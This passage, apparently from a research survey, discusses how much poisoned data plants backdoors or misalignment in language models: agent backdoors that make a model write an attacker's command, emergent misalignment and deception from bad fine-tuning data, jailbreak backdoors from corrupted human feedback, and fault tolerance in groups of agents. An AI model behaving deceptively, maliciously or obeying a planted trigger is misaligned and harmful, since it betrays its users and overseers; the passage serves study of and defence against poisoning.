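With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones produced no German answers from Qwen3-8B, 500 produced some, and 1,500 produced 70.0%. The minimum number of poisoned lists also depended on batch size and the number of clean lists. With 500 poisoned lists, the backdoor failed at small batch sizes and appeared only as batches approached an average of one poisoned list each. Raising the number of clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 nearly eliminated this 500-list backdoor. With 1,500 poisoned lists, however, the backdoor survived among 400,000 clean ones, even though the average batch held only about half a poisoned list.

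## Which trained-in behaviours still depend on the share of bad data?

Broad changes in a model's character depend most clearly on the share of bad data. If bad training data pushes a model towards general malice, every good answer pushes it the other way. Training a model to respond to a trigger with complicated actions takes far more poisoned data than training it to respond with gibberish, but experiments have not settled whether the success of the complicated attacks depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share.

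### Backdoors that make an agent act

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. The backdoor makes them write a command that would run an attacker's program. The experimenters trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then gave each model three rounds of clean training: fine-tuning on worked examples (about half of them command-line tasks), training on human preferences about safety, and reinforcement learning on more command-line tasks.

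One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that a user's own request might contain. The experimenters sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 triggered prompts. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command, because an attacker may need only one. After all the clean training, the average success rates over three random seeds were:

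| Model size | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Measured per answer, the largest model's rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of poison in the same amount of text, so neither the count nor the share can explain why success rose with size. The experimenters suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training.

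They also trained models with less poison, once for each setting. In these runs the smaller models had smaller datasets, roughly in proportion to their size. With the rare string, the results were:

| Model size | Dataset (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 600 million | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
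| 600 million | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Neither count nor share predicts these results well. The same 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three models, and the lowest rate came from the model with the largest poisoned share. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 50,000 documents among 40 billion tokens gave a higher success rate than about 500,000 among 100 billion, where the best of three seeds reached 9.4%.

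Chance probably explains much of this. At 0.1% poison, the three seeds of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, and the table shows the highest. The drop from 20.0% to about 1% may exaggerate the effect of using less poison. The largest model's dataset also stayed the same size, so the count and share of poison fell together, and comparing its runs could not separate their effects even without noise.

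### Why a command is harder to plant than gibberish

In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, two using the rare string and three the ordinary one, the backdoor never worked. The same number was enough to produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from document length. The agent study's documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish study, so 2,500 of them are closer in total length to 250 of the longer ones. But 2,500 also had almost no effect.

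Almost any disordered text counts as gibberish, but the attacker's command works only if the model reproduces particular details exactly. The agent must also apply what it learned from web text in a conversation format it learns only later. And it must produce the attacker's command instead of the normal ones, even though it was trained on tens of thousands of clean examples that cover the same kind of request without the trigger.

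Clean training can bring out a backdoor as well as weaken it. In the largest model, the ordinary string worked on 30.2% of prompts before fine-tuning and 92.0% afterwards, once the model had learned the format. The gibberish backdoor planted by Zhang and colleagues survived later training with one million poisoned tokens, while ten million gave the largest agent a success rate of only 0.8% with the rare string. The exactness of the command may therefore matter as much as the extra training. The agent study tested only a fixed command, so it doesn't show how much poison an attacker would need for a command that adapts to the situation.

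### Different behaviours in different models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, fine-tuned about 800 models with backdoors to test methods of finding triggers. Most had a poisoned share of 10%. For each combination of model and behaviour, the strongest backdoor had this success rate:

| Behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
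| Complying with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Answering in a negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Criticising one particular person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Backdoor success did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was the easiest model to backdoor into complying with harmful requests but the hardest to backdoor into mislabelling them. The share of bad data that works for one behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the share needed for another, even in the same model.

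The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the models come from several developers. Hughes and colleagues also trained the 70-billion-parameter model only through adapters, but trained all the parameters of some smaller models. Some of the figures overstate the trigger's effect, because Gemma complied with 45% of harmful requests without it.

### Bad behaviour without a trigger

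In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for general misbehaviour produced by narrow bad training data.

Removing the trigger from the ridge regression in the previous section shows why clean data should counteract such a change. The m bad examples and n clean ones now have the same input, so a single weight t has to fit both. Training minimises

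m(1 − t)² + nt² + λt²

which gives

t = m / (m + n + λ)

When λ is small, t is close to the share of bad examples. With λ = 10, 300 bad examples alone give t = 0.97, and adding 5,700 clean examples lowers t to 0.05. If the bad examples had a trigger, t for a triggered request would still be 0.97 after the clean examples were added.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested mixtures of good and bad data on GPT-4o, using 6,000 examples each time. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500) were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% (4,500) were insecure code. The experiment can't show whether the count or the share mattered, because the total was fixed.

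The rate of misaligned answers did not rise linearly with the share of bad data, although the regression would suggest it did. With 5% bad data the model gave no misaligned answers, but an internal feature that Wang and colleagues associate with toxic characters was already more active. The bad data may shift the model gradually and change its answers only once the shift is large enough.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, varied the number of bad examples without adding any clean data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on bad advice from Wang and colleagues' collection. When trained on all 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers to the test questions about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set.

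Cutting the count twentyfold made little difference when the share stayed at 100%. But 300 bad examples mixed with 5,700 good ones had no visible effect on GPT-4o. The two studies used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results fit better with an effect that depends on the share than with one that depends on the count. A direct test would add clean examples while keeping the number of bad ones fixed, and then increase both in the same proportion. None of these mixture experiments did both.

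There is still a minimum, since a random 1% of the bad advice, or 59 examples, produced little misalignment. But at 16 examples per step, that was only four training steps, all before the learning rate reached its full value. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1% restored most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% had barely any effect. The choice of examples also mattered at 5%, where different selections gave misalignment rates from 20% to 60%.

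*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a fixed amount of bad data had a stronger broad effect when it was spread over more topics, though only for one model at one scale.

### Dishonesty at lower shares

Some changes in behaviour that need no trigger appear at much lower shares of bad data. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical answers into ordinary instruction data and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% bad data, the honesty score fell by 25% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 8% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

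In a second test, Hu and colleagues checked for answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning. They put the share of bad data needed for clear deception at about 2% for Qwen and 30% for Llama. The Llama figure is uncertain because the peak at 30% may be noise. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after training on clean data alone, 30.6% with 30% bad data and 26.7% with 50%. The researchers varied the share of bad data but did not vary the count separately.

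*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty with 1–5% bad data. Lowering the share from 50% improved honesty only marginally. So even when an effect depends on the share of bad data, diluting that data may help little until the share is very small.

### How dilution can create a trigger

Clean data can remove misbehaviour from ordinary conversations but leave it in contexts that resemble the bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary chat questions. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were misaligned for every mixture, even with 90% insecure code.

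They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. With this instruction, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%. Some misalignment remained even at a 5% share. The formatting instruction acted as a trigger, though nobody had planted it. The chat examples contradicted malice in ordinary conversation but not in requests that looked like programming.

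The kind of clean data may also explain why Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment on ordinary questions with 75% insecure code, whereas Dubiński and colleagues found almost none with 90%. Wang and colleagues diluted the insecure code with secure code, which is less directly related to ordinary conversation than chat answers are. The two studies also used different test questions and graders.

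Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern when the clean and bad data were alike in form. They trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to a matched question that didn't mention fishing. As the poisonous share grew, GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave without the trigger, on questions unrelated to fish.

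When the bad data carries a deliberate trigger, adding clean data may strengthen the model's response to the trigger, as in the reward-hacking experiment by Clarke and colleagues, or barely weaken it. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of triggered prompts when the training data included no benign examples, and 18.5% with the largest proportion tested. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.5%, and it was zero even when there was no benign data. The regression doesn't predict that zero, because it needs clean examples to separate the trigger from the task.

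Training on clean data can quickly reduce misalignment caused by bad data. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with 10,000 chat examples, then tested the model with and without the Python instruction. With the instruction, 0.41% of answers across the eight test questions were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, and most of the remaining misalignment came from two of the questions.

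## How many corrupted ratings or raters can change a reward model?

A few hundred false judgements can corrupt a reward model's scores on prompts that contain a trigger. Changing its scores in general requires falsifying a substantial share of all the judgements. Either attack can take far fewer dishonest raters than these amounts suggest, because a few people often do most of the rating.

### From judgements to scores

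Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Some public chatbot leaderboards use the same formula to turn votes into rankings.

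In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers of its own and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's score as

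r = β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

and puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on the raters' choices then changes the language model directly. A larger β keeps it closer to the starting model.

Suppose 1,000 comparisons each set a polite answer against a rude one, and raters prefer the polite answer in 900. The reward model that best fits these judgements scores politeness higher than rudeness by log(900/100), or 2.20. An attacker who flips 100 of the 900 judgements cuts this lead to log(800/200), or 1.39. With 10,000 comparisons and the same split, 100 flips cut the lead only to 2.09, and the attacker needs 1,000 flips to cut it to 1.39. In either case, the attacker must flip just over 40% of the comparisons to reverse the preference. Random errors do less damage than the same number of deliberate flips because they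 partly cancel.

Now suppose that only 30 comparisons concern one rare medicine, and raters preferred the safer advice in 27 of them. If the reward model can score this topic separately, adding 25 false judgements to the other 3 gives the dangerous advice a majority of 28 to 27. As with the mislabelled bird photographs, the size of the rest of the dataset makes no difference. If the attacker uses a trigger, as in other backdoors, almost no honest judgements contradict the false ones, because honest comparisons rarely contain the trigger.

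### Corrupting the reward model, then the language model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest rater who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They used about 42,500 public comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make a chatbot harmless. They measured how often the reward model still gave the safer answer the higher score when the trigger was present:

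| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | 7-billion-parameter reward model | 13-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, accuracy stayed close to its original level even with 10% poison, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

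The backdoor appeared in the language model only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model. One reason is that the attacker, who labels the answers in the first stage, has less control over the second. There the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker influences training only through the corrupted scores and the prompts that contain the trigger. If the language model rarely writes a harmful answer, training has few chances to reward one.

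The reward model's preference also has to be strong enough. With 0.5% poison, the smaller reward model favoured the harmful answer in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which is a weak and inconsistent incentive. With 5% poison, it did so in 71.8% of pairs, and by wider margins. A backdoor limited to requests about murder worked with 3% poison.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number the model trains on. Their evidence is that two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, although the two passes exposed the model to more triggered prompts (about 2,550 against 2,130). But the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and the reward model in the 3% run had learned from fewer poisoned comparisons. They never varied the dataset size, so their results can't separate the effects of share and count.

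### Which examples and triggers the attacker uses

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with DPO. One attack corrupted 3% of the comparisons to make a model mention a company or a political subject whenever the prompt ended with a trigger. The rise in mentions, averaged over four subjects, ranged from under 1 percentage point in one model to 82 in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

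They also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the carmaker Tesla, they fitted

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is how often the model mentions Tesla and r is the poisoned share. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. This can't continue for long, because a frequency can't exceed 100%. The equation they fitted for mentions of Donald Trump by the same model already gives an impossible 189% at a share of 3%, where the measured increase was 86 points. The size of the dataset stayed fixed, so the equation would fit equally well with the number of poisoned comparisons in place of the share.

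The effect depended heavily on the trigger. With 3% poison, the trigger "What do you think?" raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points in that Llama model, "please" by 6.7 and "energy saving mode" by 93.6. Fu and colleagues observe that triggers unrelated to the surrounding text tend to work better. This may be partly because people often write "please" in ordinary requests, and the model learns from those clean examples to answer without mentioning Tesla.

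Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr to attack DPO. When they chose comparisons at random, they had to poison 4–5% of the data, about the same as with PPO. They then trained a model on clean data and used it to pick the comparisons whose reversal would affect training most. On a scale of harmfulness from 1 to 5, a Llama model with 0.5% selected poison scored 3.42 after five passes through the data, and one with 4% random poison scored 3.43. Poisoning 212 selected comparisons therefore had about the same effect as poisoning about 1,700 random ones.

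Such an attacker needs to know much more than an ordinary rater does. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that the best comparisons to poison differed between models, with almost no overlap between Llama and the other two they tested. Rando and Tramèr had tried selecting the most harmful examples for PPO and gained little.

Without a trigger, the attack was far harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to flip 25% of the comparisons when they deliberately selected which ones to flip, and 50% when they chose at random. This fits the example of polite and rude answers, in which honest judgements directly oppose the false ones. The experiments all used the same dataset size, so these percentages could also be restated as counts.

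These studies don't show that DPO is generally easier to poison than RLHF. A DPO model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured negative remarks about AI whenever the subject came up. The attack success rate was 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. The paper's explanation is that DPO rewards a gap in likelihood between two answers, and training can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the attacker's answer likely enough for the model to write it. Defences against noisy labels may not help much against poisoning. Fu and colleagues found that rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, reduced the average effect of another attack only from 30.0 to 28.6 points.

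### Varying honest and poisoned feedback separately

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues varied the numbers of honest and poisoned ratings separately. Their simulated attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and vote answers up or down but couldn't write the answers. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the votes with KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between pairs.

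The attacker tried to make the model treat false financial news as true. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement in 34% of two-option questions. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, it did so in 73%. With 200 poisoned ratings in a dataset of 2,000, it did so in 80.7%. The poisoned share was about ten times as large in the smaller dataset, but the model chose the false statement only about 8 percentage points more often. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, much as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors in ordinary fine-tuning.

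Their explanation, too, is that clean data on other subjects does not counteract the false ratings. The honest ratings came from a general collection of instructions, not from users rating answers to the same financial questions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated feedback dilutes the attack very little, but it does not show how many honest ratings of the same claim would cancel the false ones.

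The effect was also much weaker when the model had to write its own answer, with false facts repeated in only 16% of answers even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach. With 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to make it contradict what it knows. They describe the attack's effect under DPO as comparable to that under KTO, but on two-option questions about invented animals they report only 11% with DPO, against 51–65% with KTO.

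### What the theory guarantees

Mathematical results on poisoned preferences mostly concern simplified models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many added comparisons would make such a model adopt an attacker's entire pattern of behaviour. For both RLHF and DPO, they constructed attacks in which the number of added comparisons grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. These are upper bounds, so a cleverer attack might need fewer comparisons. Their lower bound for DPO subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so it is useless when that dataset is large. When the bound applies, it implies that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model.

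Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved a lower bound for flipped labels that helps explain when the size of the dataset matters. In their version of DPO, flipping one judgement changes the training gradient (the direction and size of the next adjustment) by a fixed amount, at most 2β. Let G be the size of the clean data's total gradient at the attacker's target, which measures how strongly the honest judgements push the model away from it. The flips have to cancel that push, so

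number of flips ≥ G/(2β)

If β is 0.1 and G is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. Ten times as many comparisons of the same kind raise G to about 200 and the minimum to about 1,000 flips, which is the same share of the data. Adding comparisons that exert no push at the attacker's target leaves the minimum at 100. The bound therefore behaves like a proportion when the new data are relevant to the target and like a count when they are not.

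The true minimum number of flips can be higher, because the available flips may not add up to the right direction. It can also be lower than the number used in a successful attack. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how to take a poisoned dataset and find another that produces the same reward model with fewer flips.

The same three researchers later designed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). A developer who expects at most K flips in a dataset of N comparisons removes the K comparisons whose reversal could change the gradient most, without guessing which ones the attacker flipped. The remaining error in the average gradient is at most about 6βK/N when K is much smaller than N. For a fixed number of flips, this limit shrinks as the dataset grows.

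The guarantee for the trained model is weaker. To get from the gradient to the model's parameters, the proof divides by a measure of how firmly the data determine those parameters. If only c comparisons bear on some behaviour, this measure is at most proportional to c/N. Dividing K/N by c/N leaves K/c, so the guarantee can be no better than the ratio of flips to relevant comparisons, and adding comparisons on other subjects doesn't improve it.

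### From ratings to raters

Developers can ask several people to judge each item and take the majority. Suppose that a share q of a large pool of raters is dishonest, that the developer assigns three raters to each item at random, and that honest raters always agree. Dishonest raters then hold a majority on a share

3q²(1 − q) + q³

of the items. With q = 5%, this is 0.725%, compared with 5% if one person judged each item. The size of the dataset doesn't affect the percentage, so 100,000 items would include about 725 with a dishonest majority and a million would include about 7,250.

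Honest raters often disagree, however, which gives a single dishonest rater more power. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two honest raters split on the other 27.4% of items, a dishonest third rater casts the deciding vote. With q = 5%, exactly one of the three raters is dishonest on 13.5% of items, so a lone dishonest rater would decide about 3.7% of all items, five times the share that have a dishonest majority.

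This protection depends on random assignment. If raters can choose their items, two dishonest people can outvote the third rater on any item they like, however small their share of the pool. In the earlier example, they could choose the comparisons involving the rare medicine and supply false majorities for all 25 needed to reverse the preference.

### When a few people do most of the rating

A dishonest rater's influence also depends on how many judgements they make. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of 4% each. Rando and Tramèr took their comparisons from this project and needed to poison about 5% of them to plant a backdoor in the language model. If the harmlessness comparisons were as concentrated as the data overall, one or two of these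 workers could have supplied enough poisoned comparisons. Workers normally wrote the prompts whose answers they judged, so they could also have inserted the trigger.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If they had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the data. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) studied the system in which volunteers on X write and rate notes that add context to posts. A small group of these volunteers supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings, and one apparently automated account had written 33,186 notes.

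A developer can limit the influence of prolific raters by averaging each person's judgements first and then averaging across people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used this method to check its measurements, which changed by less than one point in each category. The method could matter much more if a prolific rater were dishonest. Suppose 1,000 people supply a million judgements and one of them supplies 50,000. Weighting each person equally cuts that rater's influence from 5% to 0.1%.

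Weighting raters equally also gives fake accounts more influence. If an attacker opens 50 accounts and submits one judgement from each, those judgements are only 0.005% of the total, but the accounts are 4.8% of the raters. Equal weighting is therefore safer when the developer can verify that each account belongs to a different person.

Levine and Feizi's voting method could also give a guarantee against dishonest raters if a developer split the judgements by rater. One person could then change only one reward model's vote, however many judgements that person supplied. But each model would learn from fewer people. With 40 contractors, a developer could form at most 40 groups, and with 40 groups each reward model would learn the preferences of a single person.

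## How many faulty agents can a group tolerate?

If the members of a group can lie to one another, the group can guarantee agreement only when fewer than a third of them are faulty. In a group of ten or fewer, this proportional limit allows at most three faulty members, and often one or none. Under some decision rules, such as averaging, one faulty member can corrupt the result, however large the group is.

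A dishonest rater submits a judgement to one developer, but a dishonest agent can tell one partner one thing and another partner the opposite. Computer scientists call a participant that may behave in any way at all, including this one, a Byzantine fault. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who imagined generals camped around a city and communicating only by messenger. A commander orders the lieutenants to attack or retreat, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. A solution has to meet two conditions:

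1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose that messages carry no signature, so nobody can prove what somebody else said. With three generals, two different situations look the same to Lieutenant 1:

| Traitor | Commander tells Lieutenant 1 | Commander tells Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 |
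|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" | "Attack" | "The commander said retreat" (a lie) |
| Commander | "Attack" | "Retreat" | "The commander said retreat" (the truth) |

In the first situation the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in the second situation, so he must attack there too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. In the second situation, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats, which breaks the first condition.

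Lamport and colleagues warned readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, and referred them to an earlier rigorous proof. They also showed that three generals can't tolerate a traitor even if they only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

### Why a fourth general helps

With four generals, a simple procedure tolerates one traitor:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
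2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order arrived.
3. Each lieutenant follows the majority of the three orders now in hand, and retreats if there is no majority.

If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, the other two each hold the true order twice and at most one false order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report honestly. Even if the commander sent them different orders, they all end up with the same three orders and make the same choice.

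In general, a group of N members can tolerate m traitors only if N ≥ 3m + 1, which computer scientists usually write as n ≥ 3f + 1. The proof builds on the fact that three generals cannot tolerate one traitor. Suppose that some procedure let six generals tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the procedure would still work and three generals could tolerate a traitor, which is impossible.

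Tolerating more traitors takes more rounds of relaying and many more messages. In Lamport and colleagues' procedure, four generals exchange 9 messages to tolerate one traitor, seven exchange 156 to tolerate two, and ten exchange 3,609 to tolerate three.

### Quorums, signatures and deadlines

The same bound appears in systems that act once a required number of members, called a quorum, have approved. Since m faulty members may never reply, the group can't wait for more than N − m approvals. Any two sets of N − m members have at least N − 2m members in common. A faulty member may approve two conflicting decisions but an honest one won't, so the overlap must contain at least one honest member. That requires N − 2m ≥ m + 1, which again gives N ≥ 3m + 1.

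With ten members and three faulty ones, the quorum is seven, and any two quorums share at least four members, at least one of whom must be honest. With nine members the quorum is six, and two quorums may share only the three faulty members, so the group could approve two conflicting decisions.

Lamport and colleagues proved that unforgeable signatures remove the limit in the generals' problem, allowing agreement with any number of traitors. Suppose a traitorous commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other. When the lieutenants compare messages, both see that the commander signed contradictory orders, and both can apply the same rule, such as retreating.

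The generals can agree on a bad decision, because traitors can still vote dishonestly. If the generals decide by majority, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided.

The result for signatures also assumes that members can tell when a message is missing, which in practice means they stop waiting after a deadline. If messages can be late by an unknown amount, members can't tell a slow member from a faulty one. The quorum argument then applies again, so the group needs 3m + 1 members even with signatures. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if there is no limit on delays, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision when even one member might crash.

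### From a share to a small count

| Members (N) | Faulty members tolerated (m) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 33 | 33% |

Groups of language-model agents are usually at the top of this table. *WebWeaver* (2026) puts the typical size of practical systems at 2 to 10 agents. Expanding such a group from four agents to six does not increase the number of faulty agents it can tolerate.

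Adding members helps if they fail independently and rarely. If each agent has a 5% chance of being faulty, a group of four has more faulty members than it can tolerate 1.4% of the time, and a group of ten 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 40%, which is above the one-third limit, the larger group does worse: it has too many faulty members 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the group of four.

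Identical copies of a model don't fail independently. If the model has a backdoor, every copy has it. An input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others too. In the extreme case where all copies fail together, the 5% risk stays at 5% however many copies the developer adds. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion in small groups of models made their estimates more accurate, but reports that this benefit was limited in groups of three copies of the same model.

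### Fake members

An attacker who can easily create fake members can control any share of a group. A group of 100 honest members no longer satisfies the bound once an attacker adds 50 fake ones. Douceur named this kind of attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and studied what a network can do about it without a central authority that checks identities.

A network can require each applicant to prove that it has some resource, such as computing power, but an attacker with g times the resources of the weakest member can still pass for g members. If the network tolerates faults in a third of its identities and g is 10, it can tolerate only a thirtieth of its real participants being hostile. The network must also test all applicants at once, or the attacker can reuse the same computer to create one identity after another.

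Another option is to admit anyone for whom q existing members vouch, but then q hostile members can admit an unlimited number of fake ones. A fixed number of hostile members can therefore defeat a network designed to tolerate a certain share of faulty ones. Douceur concluded that large networks can't realistically prevent such attacks without a trusted authority.

### How the decision rule sets the unit

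If an action needs k votes out of N, then k bad members can force it against everyone else's wishes, and N − k + 1 can block it:

| Votes needed to act | Can force, of 10 | Can force, of 100 | Can block, of 10 | Can block, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 | 51 | 5 | 50 |
| At least two-thirds | 7 | 67 | 4 | 34 |
| All members | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one member | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

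Under the first two rules, the number of bad members needed grows with the group, so the threat depends on their proportion. Under unanimity, forcing an action takes every member, but a single bad member can block one in a group of any size. When any member can act alone, a single bad member can force an action, but blocking one takes every member. A veto rule works like unanimity, except that silence counts as consent, so a crashed member blocks a unanimous vote but not a vote with vetoes.

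The number of agents needed to force an action and the number needed to block one always add up to N + 1, so a rule that makes harmful actions harder to force also makes useful ones easier to block. Which rule is safer depends on whether acting wrongly or failing to act would do more damage.

*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes six agents that voted on legal provisions by majority rule, one of them instructed to play an adversary. With one of the models, the adversary voted against 94% of provisions, but its single vote couldn't defeat any of them. Under a unanimity rule, the same votes would have blocked nearly all of the provisions.

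### Averages and Krum

Developers often split the training of a model among many machines, called workers. Each worker calculates an update from its share of the data, and a server combines the updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the server can't tolerate even one Byzantine worker if it combines the updates linearly, meaning that it multiplies each update by a fixed weight and adds the results.

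Suppose ten workers each send one number to a server, which averages them. If the nine honest workers all send 2, a faulty worker can make the average −5 by sending −68, since (18 − 68)/10 = −5. With 1,000 workers, it would have to send −6,998 to get the same result. A larger group requires a more extreme false number, but one faulty worker is still enough. To hit an exact target, that worker also has to know or guess what the others will send.

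Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which selects one update instead of averaging them all:

1. For each update, the server finds the N − m − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours.
3. It uses the update with the lowest total.

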